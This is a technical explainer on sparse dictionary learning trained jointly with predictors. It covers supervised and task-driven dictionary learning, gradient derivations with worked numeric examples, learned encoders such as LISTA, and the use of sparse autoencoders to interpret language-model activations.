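# Sparse dictionary learning with jointly trained predictors: does it make neural representations interpretable?

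## What is a sparse code, and what does it mean to train a predictor with it?

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods in signal processing and machine learning that represent each piece of data, such as a patch of a photograph or the internal state of a neural network, as a weighted sum of a few patterns learned from examples. The full set of patterns is the dictionary, and each pattern is an atom. The list of weights on the atoms is the code, and a sparse code has nearly all of its entries at zero for any one input. Neuroscientists and engineers began using learned dictionaries in the 1990s and 2000s to model vision and restore images. More recently, interpretability researchers have used sparse codes to study what a neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. The raw internal state of a large network is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything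 alone, while a code with a few dozen nonzero entries is at least short enough to read.

Reading the code is more useful if the output depends on it. The predictor is the part of a system that computes the task output from the code. It may be a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results, or all the later layers of a network. A designer can train the predictor and the dictionary at the same time, so that the atoms suit the task as well as the data. Ideally, a person could then check whether the few active entries behind a prediction are good grounds for it. Researchers disagree about how far this works, partly because they use the same words, especially "feature", for different things.

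### Three colours in two dimensions

Suppose a layer of a network has only two neurons, so its state is a pair of numbers, and it has to record the strength of three colours of light. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses colours in two dimensions as an illustration, to which we can add some numbers. Three atoms of length one are placed at equal angles around a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). Weights cannot be negative. A red light of strength 2 then gives the state (2, 0).

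The code (2, 0, 0), two parts red and nothing else, rebuilds that state exactly. So do (3, 1, 1) and infinitely many other codes, because equal amounts of the three atoms cancel. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions allows many codes that rebuild the same input, and sparse coding uses the one with the fewest non-zero entries. The number of non-zero entries is the code's L0. Work on language models usually gives L0 as an average over many inputs, so if nine lights out of ten have one colour and the tenth has two, L0 is 1.1.

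An encoder computes the code from the state. A simple one takes the inner product of the state with each atom and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). For the red light, the inner products are 2, −1 and −1, so the encoder returns (2, 0, 0). The two values of −1 are interference, which occurs because the red atom overlaps with the green and blue atoms. Coherence measures the worst overlap as the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, here 0.5. The encoder depends on few colours shining at once. Red and green light, both at strength 2, give the state (1, 1.73), for which the encoder returns (1, 1, 0), the right colours at half their strength. White light, with all three colours equally strong, gives the state (0, 0), so the encoder returns all zeros.

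A predictor can then score how warm the light is, with weights of 1.5 on red, 0.2 on green and −1 on blue. The red light scores 3, all of it from the red entry. This makes it easy to see what the score depends on, provided that the red entry really represents red.

### The objective

In practice nobody supplies the atoms. Dictionary learning looks for the atoms and the codes together, by making the following sum small over the training inputs:

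$$\min_{D,\,z}\;\sum_i \Big(\|x_i - D z_i\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z_i\|_1\Big),\qquad \text{every atom of length 1}$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, and $z_i$ is the code for that input. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty is λ times the L1 norm of the code, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity.

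Penalising L0 itself, though it may seem more natural, raises two problems. First, finding the best small subset of atoms is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014, *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*). Second, networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small steps down the slope of the loss. A count of non-zero entries has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The condition on the length of the atoms stops training from halving every entry and doubling every atom, which would halve the penalty without making the code sparser.

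The L1 penalty also makes entries too small. With the correct colour atoms, the best entry for a single light of strength s is s − λ/2, and a colour weaker than λ/2 gets no entry at all, even if it matters to a later prediction. One common alternative, TopK, removes the penalty and has the encoder keep only the K largest entries. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe both versions in *Position*.

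Classical algorithms alternate between solving for the codes with the dictionary fixed and updating the dictionary with the codes fixed (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025, *From superposition to sparse codes*). Solving for each input's code separately is slow when there are billions of inputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead trains an encoder, typically one linear layer followed by ReLU, that maps each input directly to its code. This is faster but can be less accurate. For the red and green light, solving the objective with a very small λ returns nearly (2, 2, 0), while the one-step encoder above returned (1, 1, 0). Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, SAEs with such simple encoders fall short of the best possible recovery.

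The idea of learning the dictionary came from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether sparseness could explain why simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They fitted 192 atoms to patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, using a reconstruction error plus a sparseness cost. The great majority of the atoms became localised, oriented strokes much like the cells' receptive fields. Principal component analysis, which looks for orthogonal directions of greatest variance, had produced mostly patterns that resemble no known cell. A year later, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field studied overcomplete codes, which have more elements than the input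 has effective dimensions. According to Mairal and colleagues, signal processing had long used sparse sums with off-the-shelf dictionaries such as wavelets, and learned dictionaries then spread through image, audio and vision research. None of this early work on natural images involved a label or a task. SAEs for language models apply the same approach to a network's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on, instead of pixels.

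### Why activations need decoding

In some vision models, a good number of neurons each stand for one thing, but such neurons seem rare in large language models. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context, so a reader learns very little from knowing that it is active.

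The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assigns each feature a direction, collects the directions as the columns of a matrix W, and defines the representation as being in superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. The three colours meet this test because three directions in a plane cannot be linearly independent. Elhage and colleagues also trained a small model to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five in superposition, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Later work examines why larger networks would represent features this way and how they compute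 with them.

Looking for a dictionary of directions makes sense only if activations behave roughly like sums. Klindt and colleagues provide some direct evidence that they do. They added a vision network's representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball and got a good approximation to its representation of a picture containing both, whereas adding the pixels of two pictures gives only a blurred mixture.

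Still, superposition in large language models is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. Finding interpretable atoms is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

### Four ways to train a dictionary and a predictor

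A system with a sparse code and a predictor has two losses. The reconstruction loss, together with its sparsity penalty, measures how well a few atoms rebuild the input. The prediction loss measures how far the output is from its target. The common arrangements differ in which weights each loss updates.

| Arrangement | Reconstruction loss changes | Prediction loss changes | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
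| Dictionary first, predictor afterwards | dictionary, encoder | predictor | dictionary and encoder, once the predictor starts to learn |
| Dictionary and predictor jointly | dictionary, encoder | dictionary, encoder, predictor | nothing |
| Dictionary through a frozen network's output | dictionary, encoder (if the designer keeps this loss) | dictionary, encoder | all weights of the network |
| Whole network with sparse codes inside | network weights (if the designer adds this loss) | all learned weights | the dictionary, in designs that set it by formula |

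Training the dictionary first is the simplest approach, and most people who use SAEs for classification have done it this way. Its limitation is that training selects entries that lower the reconstruction error, whether or not they help with the task. Peng and colleagues report a test of this approach by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who used 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one set of classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and another on the codes of an SAE for the same model. The SAE classifiers did no better, even when data were scarce or labels noisy. This is not very surprising, because an SAE computes its code from the activations. The code therefore cannot contain information that the activations lack, and the argument for using it has to be that people can read it.

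Joint training adds the prediction loss to the objective:

$$\sum_i \Big(\|x_i - D z_i\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z_i\|_1 + \gamma\,\ell\big(y_i, f(z_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the predictor, $y_i$ the correct answer, ℓ the prediction loss and γ its weight. The task affects the dictionary only when γ is above zero. The dictionary can then keep an entry for a faint blue that barely affects the reconstruction but determines the label. Using the prediction loss to update D takes some care, because the code is itself the solution of a minimisation that involves D.

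In the third row of the table, the network is already trained. Training the dictionary replaces the original activation $x$ with the rebuilt activation $Dz$, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with the network's original output. The error is backpropagated through the frozen layers, but only the dictionary and the encoder are updated. This pushes the dictionary towards whatever the later layers use. The target output includes the network's mistakes, as it should if the dictionary is to help find them. But the network in use still runs on $x$, so the remainder, $x - Dz$, still affects its outputs, and no dictionary entry describes it. The same is true of any post hoc dictionary, meaning one learned from a trained network that stays frozen.

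Building the codes into the network removes that gap at the layers that use them. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) do this with the ParityTransformer, a language model on the scale of GPT-2 with a sparse code before the input of every MLP block (the part of each layer that transforms one token's state at a time). The block does not receive anything the encoder leaves out. A formula fixes the dictionary's atoms in advance, so training on prediction changes the weights around the dictionary but not the dictionary itself. This is joint training in a broad sense, because the codes and the computation that uses them develop together.

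### What "feature" means

Mack and colleagues separate three uses of the word "feature", and much confusion in this field comes from mixing them up. A representational feature is a direction in the dictionary. A computational feature is an active component that the network's later computation causally depends on, for a given task and input. A conceptual feature is a property of the data, such as "is a noun"; "factor" is a less ambiguous word for it. The colour example was built so that the three coincide. The atom at (1, 0) is a direction in the dictionary, the warmth score depends on its entry, and the entry is non-zero only when there is red light.

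In a real network, the entries that track factors may not be the ones the computation depends on. An entry may be active on nearly every noun while the later layers don't use it. The later layers may also depend heavily on an entry that nobody has a name for, such as one active on some nouns, a few dates and the word "however". A probe, a small classifier that predicts a factor from the entries, tests whether entries track factors. An ablation, which sets an entry to zero and runs the rest of the network again, tests whether the computation depends on that entry. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. Mack and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs of different designs score about equally on probes but behave differently under interventions.

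Peng and colleagues define a feature differently, as one of the numbers that represent an input, and count it as interpretable if its values follow the presence or absence of a single concept. Barez and colleagues require a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, which combines all three of Mack's senses in one definition. This is a reasonable goal but a risky definition, because calling a direction a "feature" then asserts two things that someone still has to test.

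### Inspection and audit

Researchers inspect a code by working out what each entry stands for. They usually collect the inputs on which the entry is largest and look for what those inputs share. Early SAEs on a small language model had entries that fit descriptions such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". Dictionaries are now far too large to describe by hand, so a language model typically writes the descriptions, and researchers score them by how well they predict the entry's value on other texts.

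An audit has to find a fault that nobody specified in advance and show that the prediction depends on it. Peng and colleagues draw a related distinction between acting on known concepts, where they concede that SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods, and discovering unknown ones, where they think SAEs are strong. Their examples of discovery include finding spurious correlations in existing predictive models. After finding a candidate correlation, an audit still has to test whether it causally affects the prediction.

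Suppose a chest X-ray classifier relies on the lettering that one hospital prints on its films. A radiologist inspects the dictionary and finds accurately named entries for rib edges, the outline of the heart and fluid at the base of the lung. If the dictionary is post hoc, it may have no entry for the lettering, which covers few pixels and adds little to the reconstruction error. The classifier would still use the lettering through the part of the representation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. If the classifier receives only the code, whatever it relies on must pass through some entry. But the lettering could have its own uninspected entry among a hundred thousand, or it could be encoded in small shifts across forty entries whose names are all roughly right. In the first case, zeroing the entry and recomputing the diagnosis would expose the dependence, once somebody thought to test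 that entry. In the second, testing each entry separately might show almost nothing.

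## How are the dictionary and the predictor optimised together?

In joint training, the predictor learns from the codes, the codes depend on the dictionary, and the best dictionary depends on the predictor. The earliest methods handled this circular dependence by holding some of these parts fixed while adjusting the others. Researchers then worked out how the prediction loss changes when a dictionary atom changes, even though the code comes from a separate minimisation. Many later systems avoid that minimisation by training a network to compute the code.

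### One objective for the dictionary and the classifier

Before 2008, researchers who classified images with learned dictionaries mostly did one of two things. Some learned a dictionary for each class and assigned a new image to the class whose dictionary rebuilt it best, which ignored the entries of the code. Others learned a single dictionary for reconstruction and trained a classifier on its codes afterwards. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2008), in *Supervised Dictionary Learning*, instead learned one dictionary for all the classes at the same time as the classifiers that read its codes. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the simplest version of their objective is

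$$\min_{D,\,w,\,b,\,z}\;\sum_i\Big(C\big(y_i(w^\top z_i+b)\big)+\lambda_0\|x_i-Dz_i\|_2^2+\lambda_1\|z_i\|_1\Big)+\nu\|w\|_2^2$$

The classifier's score for an image is $w^\top z+b$. The logistic loss, $C(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, is small when the score has the same sign as the label and grows when the signs differ. The weight λ₀ sets how much reconstruction counts relative to classification, and the last term keeps the classifier's weights small.

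The method optimises the codes along with the dictionary and the predictor, so a training image's code depends on its label as well as its pixels. An image labelled as a nine gets a code that reconstructs it fairly well and also scores well as a nine. A new image has no label, so the method solves for its code twice, once for each of the two possible labels, and picks the label with the lower objective value. Anyone trying to interpret the new image's code would therefore find two codes, each computed by assuming a different label.

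This objective makes the cost under the correct label small. For classification, it matters more that the cost under the wrong label is larger. Writing $S(x,y)$ for the lowest cost of image x under label y, Mairal and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture of the two aims:

$$\mu\,C\big(S(x_i,-y_i)-S(x_i,y_i)\big)+(1-\mu)\,S(x_i,y_i)$$

At μ = 0 this is the earlier objective, and at μ = 1 it depends only on the gap between the two costs. Training starts at μ = 0 and raises μ in steps, and the final value is chosen using held-out images.

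Each round of training first solves for the codes with the dictionary and classifier fixed, then updates the dictionary and classifier with the codes fixed. In the second step, the discriminative term moves the atoms so that they rebuild an image better from the code for its correct label and worse from the code for the wrong one. But changing the atoms also changes which codes are best, and the update doesn't account for this. In the longer version of the paper, Mairal and colleagues concede that such a step doesn't necessarily reduce the discriminative loss, which is why they needed the gradual schedule for μ.

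On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, a dictionary learned for reconstruction, with a linear classifier trained afterwards, misclassified 4.33% of the test images. Joint training at μ = 0 reduced this to 3.56%, and the discriminative version reduced it to 1.05%. On USPS, a smaller set of handwritten digits, the three error rates were 6.83%, 6.67% and 3.54%. Adding a classification loss to the shared cost therefore reduced errors only slightly, and most of the improvement came from the term that compares the labels. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a standard classifier of the period, had error rates of 1.4% on MNIST and 4.2% on USPS.

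The labels changed the dictionary atoms themselves, so the improvement did not come entirely from better classifiers. Mairal and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionaries trained on USPS and discarding the classifiers. They computed ordinary sparse codes without using labels, then trained new linear classifiers on those codes. Error rates were still much lower than with dictionaries trained only for reconstruction.

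A second experiment used small patches from two photographed textures. Even after joint training on 30,000 patches, a linear classifier had an error rate of 38.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A bilinear classifier, whose score is $x^\top W z+b$, did better. Joint training cut its error rate from 18.99% to 14.26%, although it brought no gain with only 300 training patches. The weight on each entry in a bilinear classifier varies with the image, so an entry has no fixed effect on the score. The dictionaries looked quite similar before and after joint training, so looking at the atoms would not have revealed what the labels had changed. Whether the prediction loss makes atoms more readable is a separate question.

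### Treating labels as extra data

Several groups kept the alternating approach and simplified it. K-SVD is a standard algorithm for learning a dictionary by reconstruction, and Zhang and Li's discriminative K-SVD adapts it by treating each label as a few more measurements of the image. Gangeh, Farahat and colleagues (2015), in *Supervised Dictionary Learning and Sparse Representation*, write the objective as

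$$\min_{D,W,Z}\;\tfrac12\left\|\begin{bmatrix}X\\ \sqrt{\gamma}\,Y\end{bmatrix}-\begin{bmatrix}D\\ \sqrt{\gamma}\,W\end{bmatrix}Z\right\|_F^2+\lambda\|Z\|_1$$

Each column of X is an image, and the corresponding column of Y is its label, with a one in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Stacking the classifier W below the dictionary gives a taller dictionary, which existing software can learn without modification. Label-consistent K-SVD, from Jiang and colleagues, assigns each atom to a class in advance and adds a third block of rows to encourage the code of each training image to use atoms from its own class.

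Stacking the rows creates a mismatch between training and use. During training, each code has to reconstruct both the pixels and the labels. A new image has no label rows, so its code has to be computed from the upper part of the dictionary alone, and the objective doesn't ensure that the classifier will do well on these codes. Gangeh and colleagues raise other objections to joint methods in general: the problems are non-convex, so training can stop at a poor solution; most of the classifiers are linear; and there are many settings to tune.

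Part of tuning is deciding how much to weight classification against reconstruction. Ghanem and Ahuja (2011) argue in *A Probabilistic Framework for Discriminative Dictionary Learning* that the two aims often conflict. Their method estimates the weights from the data during training. It gives an image less weight if the dictionary reconstructs it badly, and gives a classifier more weight if its average loss is low. This means the user doesn't have to set the weights, and it limits the influence of noisy or mislabelled examples.

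### A code that depends only on the input

Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010), in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, took the label out of the code. They compute the code from the input and the dictionary by solving

$$z^\star(x,D)=\arg\min_z\;\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda_1\|z\|_1+\tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|z\|_2^2$$

Statisticians call this combination of an L1 penalty and a squared penalty the elastic net. The L1 part produces zeros, and the squared part keeps the solution stable when atoms are nearly parallel. The predictor and the dictionary then minimise the average prediction loss on these codes:

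$$\min_{D,\,W}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y,\,W,\,z^\star(x,D)\big)\big]+\tfrac{\nu}{2}\|W\|_F^2$$

Training and use now compute the code in the same way. The role of the reconstruction error has changed since 2008. It defines the code but doesn't appear in the outer objective, so training favours accurate reconstruction only when it helps with the task. A supervised dictionary can therefore be small. Mairal and colleagues note that dictionaries with more atoms than input dimensions often help reconstruction, but that experiments had not shown them to be necessary for classification.

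D is hard to train because an atom affects the loss only through the solution of another minimisation, and that solution has kinks. Suppose the dictionary has a single atom of length one, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0. If the inner product of the input with the atom is 0.9, the entry is 0, and if it is 1.1, the entry is 0.1. The entry stays at zero until the inner product reaches 1 and then rises linearly, so its slope is undefined at 1. With hundreds of atoms, there is a kink wherever any entry switches between zero and nonzero.

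Bradley and Bagnell had dealt with this by replacing the L1 penalty with a smooth approximation. This makes the slope easy to compute but produces small entries where there should be zeros, and so gives up the property that makes a code short enough to read. Mairal and colleagues kept the zeros. They observed that between the kinks the set of non-zero entries stays the same, and on that set the code has an explicit formula. Let Λ be the set of active entries, $D_\Lambda$ the matrix of their atoms, and $s_\Lambda$ their signs. Then

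$$(D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda+\lambda_2 I)\,z_\Lambda=D_\Lambda^\top x-\lambda_1 s_\Lambda$$

Both sides must stay equal when the dictionary changes by a small amount E. Keeping only the first-order terms gives the change in the code, $dz_\Lambda$:

$$(D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda+\lambda_2 I)\,dz_\Lambda=E_\Lambda^\top(x-Dz)-D_\Lambda^\top E\,z$$

This is implicit differentiation: it finds how the solution moves from the equation that the solution satisfies, without retracing how the solver reached it. To turn the change in the code into a change in the loss, let g be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the active entries. Define a vector β with $\beta_\Lambda=(D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda+\lambda_2 I)^{-1}g$ and zeros for every inactive entry. The gradient of the loss for one example is then

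$$\nabla_D\,\ell=(x-Dz)\,\beta^\top-D\beta\,z^\top$$

The gradient for atom j is column j of this matrix, $\beta_j(x-Dz)-z_j D\beta$. The factor $x-Dz$ is the residual, the part of the input that the code doesn't reconstruct. If a larger entry j would reduce the loss, then $\beta_j$ is negative, and gradient descent moves atom j towards the residual, which makes the entry larger on similar inputs. The second term accounts for the atom's existing contribution and its overlap with other active atoms. An atom whose entry is zero has a zero gradient, so the input doesn't change it.

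The kinks remain, but Mairal and colleagues prove that if the inputs have a continuous distribution and λ₂ is above zero, inputs that fall on a kink are so rare that the expected loss is smooth and the formula gives its true gradient. They set λ₂ to zero in most experiments without trouble. The exception was a compressed-sensing task (rebuilding image patches from a few measurements), where training failed to converge without the squared penalty.

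### One gradient step by hand

A two-dimensional example shows how the label affects an atom. Let the dictionary be the identity matrix, so atom 1 is (1, 0) and atom 2 is (0, 1). Take the input x = (2, 0.5), with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0. Because the atoms are orthogonal, shrinking each coordinate of x by 1, stopping at zero, gives the code z = (1, 0). A linear predictor with weights w = (0.5, 1) returns 0.5. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

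Suppose the label is 1. The prediction is too low by 0.5, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the code is −0.5 × w = (−0.25, −0.5). Only entry 1 is active, so β = (−0.25, 0). The code leaves out x − Dz = (1, 0.5). For atom 1 the formula gives

$$-0.25\times(1,\,0.5)\;-\;1\times(-0.25,\,0)\;=\;(0,\,-0.125)$$

Gradient descent moves atom 1 against the gradient, which tilts it towards the second coordinate. If the label is 0, the prediction is too high by the same amount, so the gradient changes sign and the atom tilts the other way. The table shows both cases for a step of size 1, with the atom then rescaled to length one and the predictor's weights left unchanged.

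| | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for atom 1 | (0, −0.125) | (0, 0.125) |
| Atom 1 after the step | (0.992, 0.124) | (0.992, −0.124) |
| New code for the same input | (1.047, 0) | (0.923, 0) |
| New prediction | 0.523 | 0.461 |

The input was the same in both cases, so what atom 1 comes to represent depends on the labels as well as the data. After many such inputs with label 1, entry 1 would represent the first coordinate plus some of the second, instead of the first alone.

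Atom 2 doesn't change, although it points exactly along the second coordinate and has the larger weight in the predictor. Increasing entry 2 would reduce the loss twice as fast as increasing entry 1, but entry 2 is zero on this input, so atom 2 has no gradient. The gradient can move only atom 1, so the second coordinate starts to affect the prediction through that atom.

The predictor learns from the same example. The gradient for w is the error times the code, or (−0.5, 0) when the label is 1. A step of size 1 would raise the first weight from 0.5 to 1 and correct the prediction without changing the dictionary. When the dictionary and predictor are trained together, the predictor can correct much of the error, and how far the atoms move depends partly on the learning rates. A label that the atoms can already predict has little effect on the dictionary, because the gradient shrinks with the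 error.

### Adding the reconstruction loss back

Labels are often scarce while unlabelled images are plentiful. For that case Mairal and colleagues add the reconstruction objective to the outer problem with a mixing weight μ:

$$(1-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,W,z^\star)\big]+\mu\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\|x-Dz^\star\|_2^2+\lambda_1\|z^\star\|_1+\tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|z^\star\|_2^2\Big]+\tfrac{\nu}{2}\|W\|_F^2$$

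Here μ = 1 means no supervision, and μ = 0 means that only the prediction loss changes the dictionary. The 2008 paper uses the opposite convention, with μ = 1 giving full weight to discrimination.

The hand-worked example shows what this weight controls. The gradient of the reconstruction term for atom 1 is minus the leftover part times the entry, or (−1, −0.5). Reconstruction therefore tilts atom 1 towards the second coordinate whatever the label is, because this helps to rebuild (2, 0.5). With label 1, the prediction loss tilts the atom the same way. With label 0, it tilts the atom the opposite way, and the second coordinate of the combined gradient is 0.125(1 − μ) − 0.5μ, which is zero at μ = 0.2. The atom tilts in the direction that improves reconstruction when μ is above 0.2, and in the direction that improves prediction when μ is below it. The value 0.2 is specific to this example,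 but a similar balance point exists wherever the two losses conflict, so the choice of μ affects what the atoms represent.

The training algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, except that each step also solves for the codes. The solver Mairal and colleagues use produces most of what is needed to compute β, so the gradient takes little extra computation. Because the problem is non-convex, the result depends on the starting point. They therefore first learn a dictionary by reconstruction alone, then fit the predictor with that dictionary fixed, and then train the two together.

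### Results on digits and drawings

For the digit experiments, Mairal and colleagues trained a dictionary and a classifier for each of the ten digits. They also enlarged the training set with copies of the images shifted by one pixel. The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified for different dictionary sizes.

| Atoms per dictionary | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dictionary learned without labels | 5.27 | 3.92 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
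| MNIST, dictionary learned for the task | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| USPS, dictionary learned without labels | 8.02 | 6.03 | 5.13 | 4.58 |
| USPS, dictionary learned for the task | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

Fifty atoms learned for the task did better than 300 learned without labels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even the largest of these dictionaries was far from overcomplete. With 300 atoms, about 15 entries were non-zero for each image. The error rate of 0.54% was about as good as the best result published at the time without more elaborate distortions of the training images, 0.60%. Digit recognition is now routine, so the error rates themselves are mainly of historical interest, but the gap between the rows still shows how much task-relevant detail a dictionary can miss when it is trained only for reconstruction.

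Adding unlabelled images helped when few labels were available. With μ starting at 1 and decreasing in steps of 0.1, the method reached error rates of 5.81%, 3.55% and 1.81% with 300, 1,000 and 5,000 labelled images. A neural network from Ranzato and colleagues had error rates of 7.18%, 3.21% and 1.52% on the same labelled images, so the sparse method did better only with 300 labels.

The art-authentication test used eight authentic works by Pieter Bruegel the Elder and five imitations. The task was to identify the authentic work in a pair known to contain one of each. For every possible pair, Mairal and colleagues trained on patches of 12 by 12 pixels from the remaining works, classified each patch of the two test images, and took a majority vote. Accuracy on single patches was 54.04% (± 2.26) with the task-driven dictionary and 51.94% (± 1.92) with the dictionary learned without labels,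 both barely better than chance. Because the vote combined very many patches, these small advantages were enough for the task-driven version to get every pair right and the other to get all but one right.

This is weak evidence for joint training. Eight authentic works and five imitations make 40 pairs, but the same 13 images recur throughout, and the methods' results differ by only one pair. Mairal and colleagues say that the task is considerably easier than judging a single work and that they are not offering a method for detecting forgeries. The experiment measured accuracy, so it can't show an art historian what the patches had in common. A tiny but consistent difference in brushwork would produce this result, and so would one in how the two groups were photographed.

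### Putting a sparse code inside a network

The same calculation lets a sparse code be used as a middle layer of a neural network. If earlier layers produce the input x, training those layers requires the gradient of the loss with respect to x, which implicit differentiation gives as Dβ. Backpropagation then carries this gradient through the earlier layers as usual. In the worked example with label 1, the gradient is (−0.25, 0), so the earlier layers would learn to make the first coordinate of x larger.

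*Task-Driven Dictionary Learning based on Convolutional Neural Network Features* (Tirer and Giryes, 2018) jointly trained three components on MNIST: the first four layers of an eight-layer convolutional network, which turned each image into 192 numbers; a dictionary of 400 atoms, which turned those numbers into a sparse code; and a linear classifier, which predicted the digit from the code. With the full training set, the system was 98.4% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the eight-layer network. With only 1,000 training images, it was slightly more accurate than that network, at 92.8% against 91.7%. Replacing the convolutional layers with a single linear map gave 97.1% and 89.8% respectively. The loss of accuracy from the sparse code was therefore modest on this easy task, and the sparsity may have helped to prevent overfitting when data were scarce, though the shorter network could also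 explain some of the improvement.

Tirer and Giryes's code became less sparse during joint training. About 10 entries were active for each image after learning by reconstruction alone, and 25 to 35 were active by the end of joint training, even though the penalty was still in place. Tirer and Giryes regard this as the representation becoming more discriminative, and accuracy did improve, but anyone reading the code has to interpret about three times as many entries for each prediction. The L1 penalty affects how the solver computes each code, but nothing in the outer objective stops the network and the dictionary from changing so that more entries pass the threshold. A designer who wants few active entries has to monitor their number (L0) during joint training or limit it directly.

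### Learned encoders

Implicit differentiation gives an accurate gradient, but every input still needs its own run of the solver, in training and in use. Neural network researchers had begun to look for a shortcut at about the time of the first supervised dictionaries. In predictive sparse decomposition, which Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun introduced in 2008, a small network F guesses the code from the input, and training adds a penalty for wrong guesses:

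$$\min_{D,\,F,\,z}\;\sum_i\Big(\|x_i-Dz_i\|_2^2+\lambda\|z_i\|_1+\alpha\|z_i-F(x_i)\|_2^2\Big)$$

The last term trains F to match the optimal code, and it also pulls the codes towards ones that F can predict. After training, F replaces the solver. Papers in this tradition call F the "predictor" because it predicts the code. This report calls F an encoder, and uses "predictor" for the model that computes a task output, such as the digit in an image, from the code. The objective above contains no labels, so a paper that reports training a dictionary jointly with a "predictor" of the code may not involve a task at all.

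Gregor and LeCun took a different approach in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010). A common way to solve for a code is to start from zero and repeat a simple correction, in which each round adds the inner products of the atoms with whatever the current code leaves out, then shrinks the result. Written as a network layer, one round is

$$z^{(k+1)}=h\big(W_e\,x+S\,z^{(k)}\big)$$

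where h is the shrinking function. For a step of size 1, $W_e=D^\top$ and $S=I-D^\top D$. The matrix S corrects for overlap between atoms. Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of rounds, treated $W_e$, S and the thresholds as weights to learn, and trained them by backpropagation to reproduce the solver's codes. They called the result LISTA, for learned ISTA, after the iterative algorithm it imitates.

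The example of three colours in two dimensions shows what the extra rounds do. If the penalty is negligible and weights cannot be negative, the first round encodes red and green light, both at strength 2, as (1, 1, 0), the same half-strength answer as the simple encoder. The weights are too low because the red and green atoms point partly in opposite directions, so each colour reduces the other's inner product. In the second round, S adds half of each colour's weight to the other's, giving (1.5, 1.5, 0). The third round gives (1.75, 1.75, 0), and the error continues to halve with each round.

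Training can make this faster for the inputs that are most common in the training data. If the off-diagonal weights in S were 1 instead of 0.5, the second round would give exactly (2, 2, 0) for the red and green light. But the same weights would turn a plain red light of strength 2 into (2, 1, 1), adding green and blue that the light doesn't contain. A short unrolled encoder is therefore accurate only for data similar to its training data. Adding a prediction loss makes the encoder behave even less like the solver, because backpropagation through all the rounds then adjusts $W_e$ and S to suit the task. The output may then not be the best sparse code for any dictionary.

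The encoder in a typical SAE performs only the first round, with its own weights and thresholds, so it does not correct for overlap. But standard software can compute its gradient without implicit differentiation.

Joint training also works differently when an encoder computes the code. In the hand-worked example, an encoder with weights (1, 0) for entry 1 and (0, 1) for entry 2, a bias of −1 on each, and ReLU gives the same code, (1, 0). With label 1, the gradient for the first row of encoder weights is −0.25 × (2, 0.5) = (−0.5, −0.125). Its second coordinate matches the one from implicit differentiation, so the encoder row tilts as the atom did, but the row also grows because nothing holds it to length one. If the predictor takes the code directly as input, the prediction loss has no gradient for the dictionary. The label then affects the atoms only indirectly, when the reconstruction loss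 adjusts them to the changed codes. As a result, the direction that activates an entry can diverge from the atom that the entry adds to the reconstruction, and a name based on the atom may not describe what activates the entry.

If the encoder uses TopK instead of ReLU, with K = 1 and no bias, it doesn't shrink the entry it keeps. The input (2, 0.5) then has the code (2, 0) and the prediction is exactly 1, so all the error under label 1 in this example came from the L1 penalty. However, a small change in the input can now make the code jump. For the input (2, 1.99) the encoder keeps the first entry and the prediction is 1, while for (2, 2.01) it keeps the second and the prediction is 2.01. With the elastic-net code, the prediction would have moved only from 1.49 to 1.51. The proof that the kinks average out relies on the code changing continuously, so it doesn't cover TopK. Backpropagation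 treats the choice of entries as fixed at each step, so it leaves out the effect of a small weight change that swaps one active entry for another.

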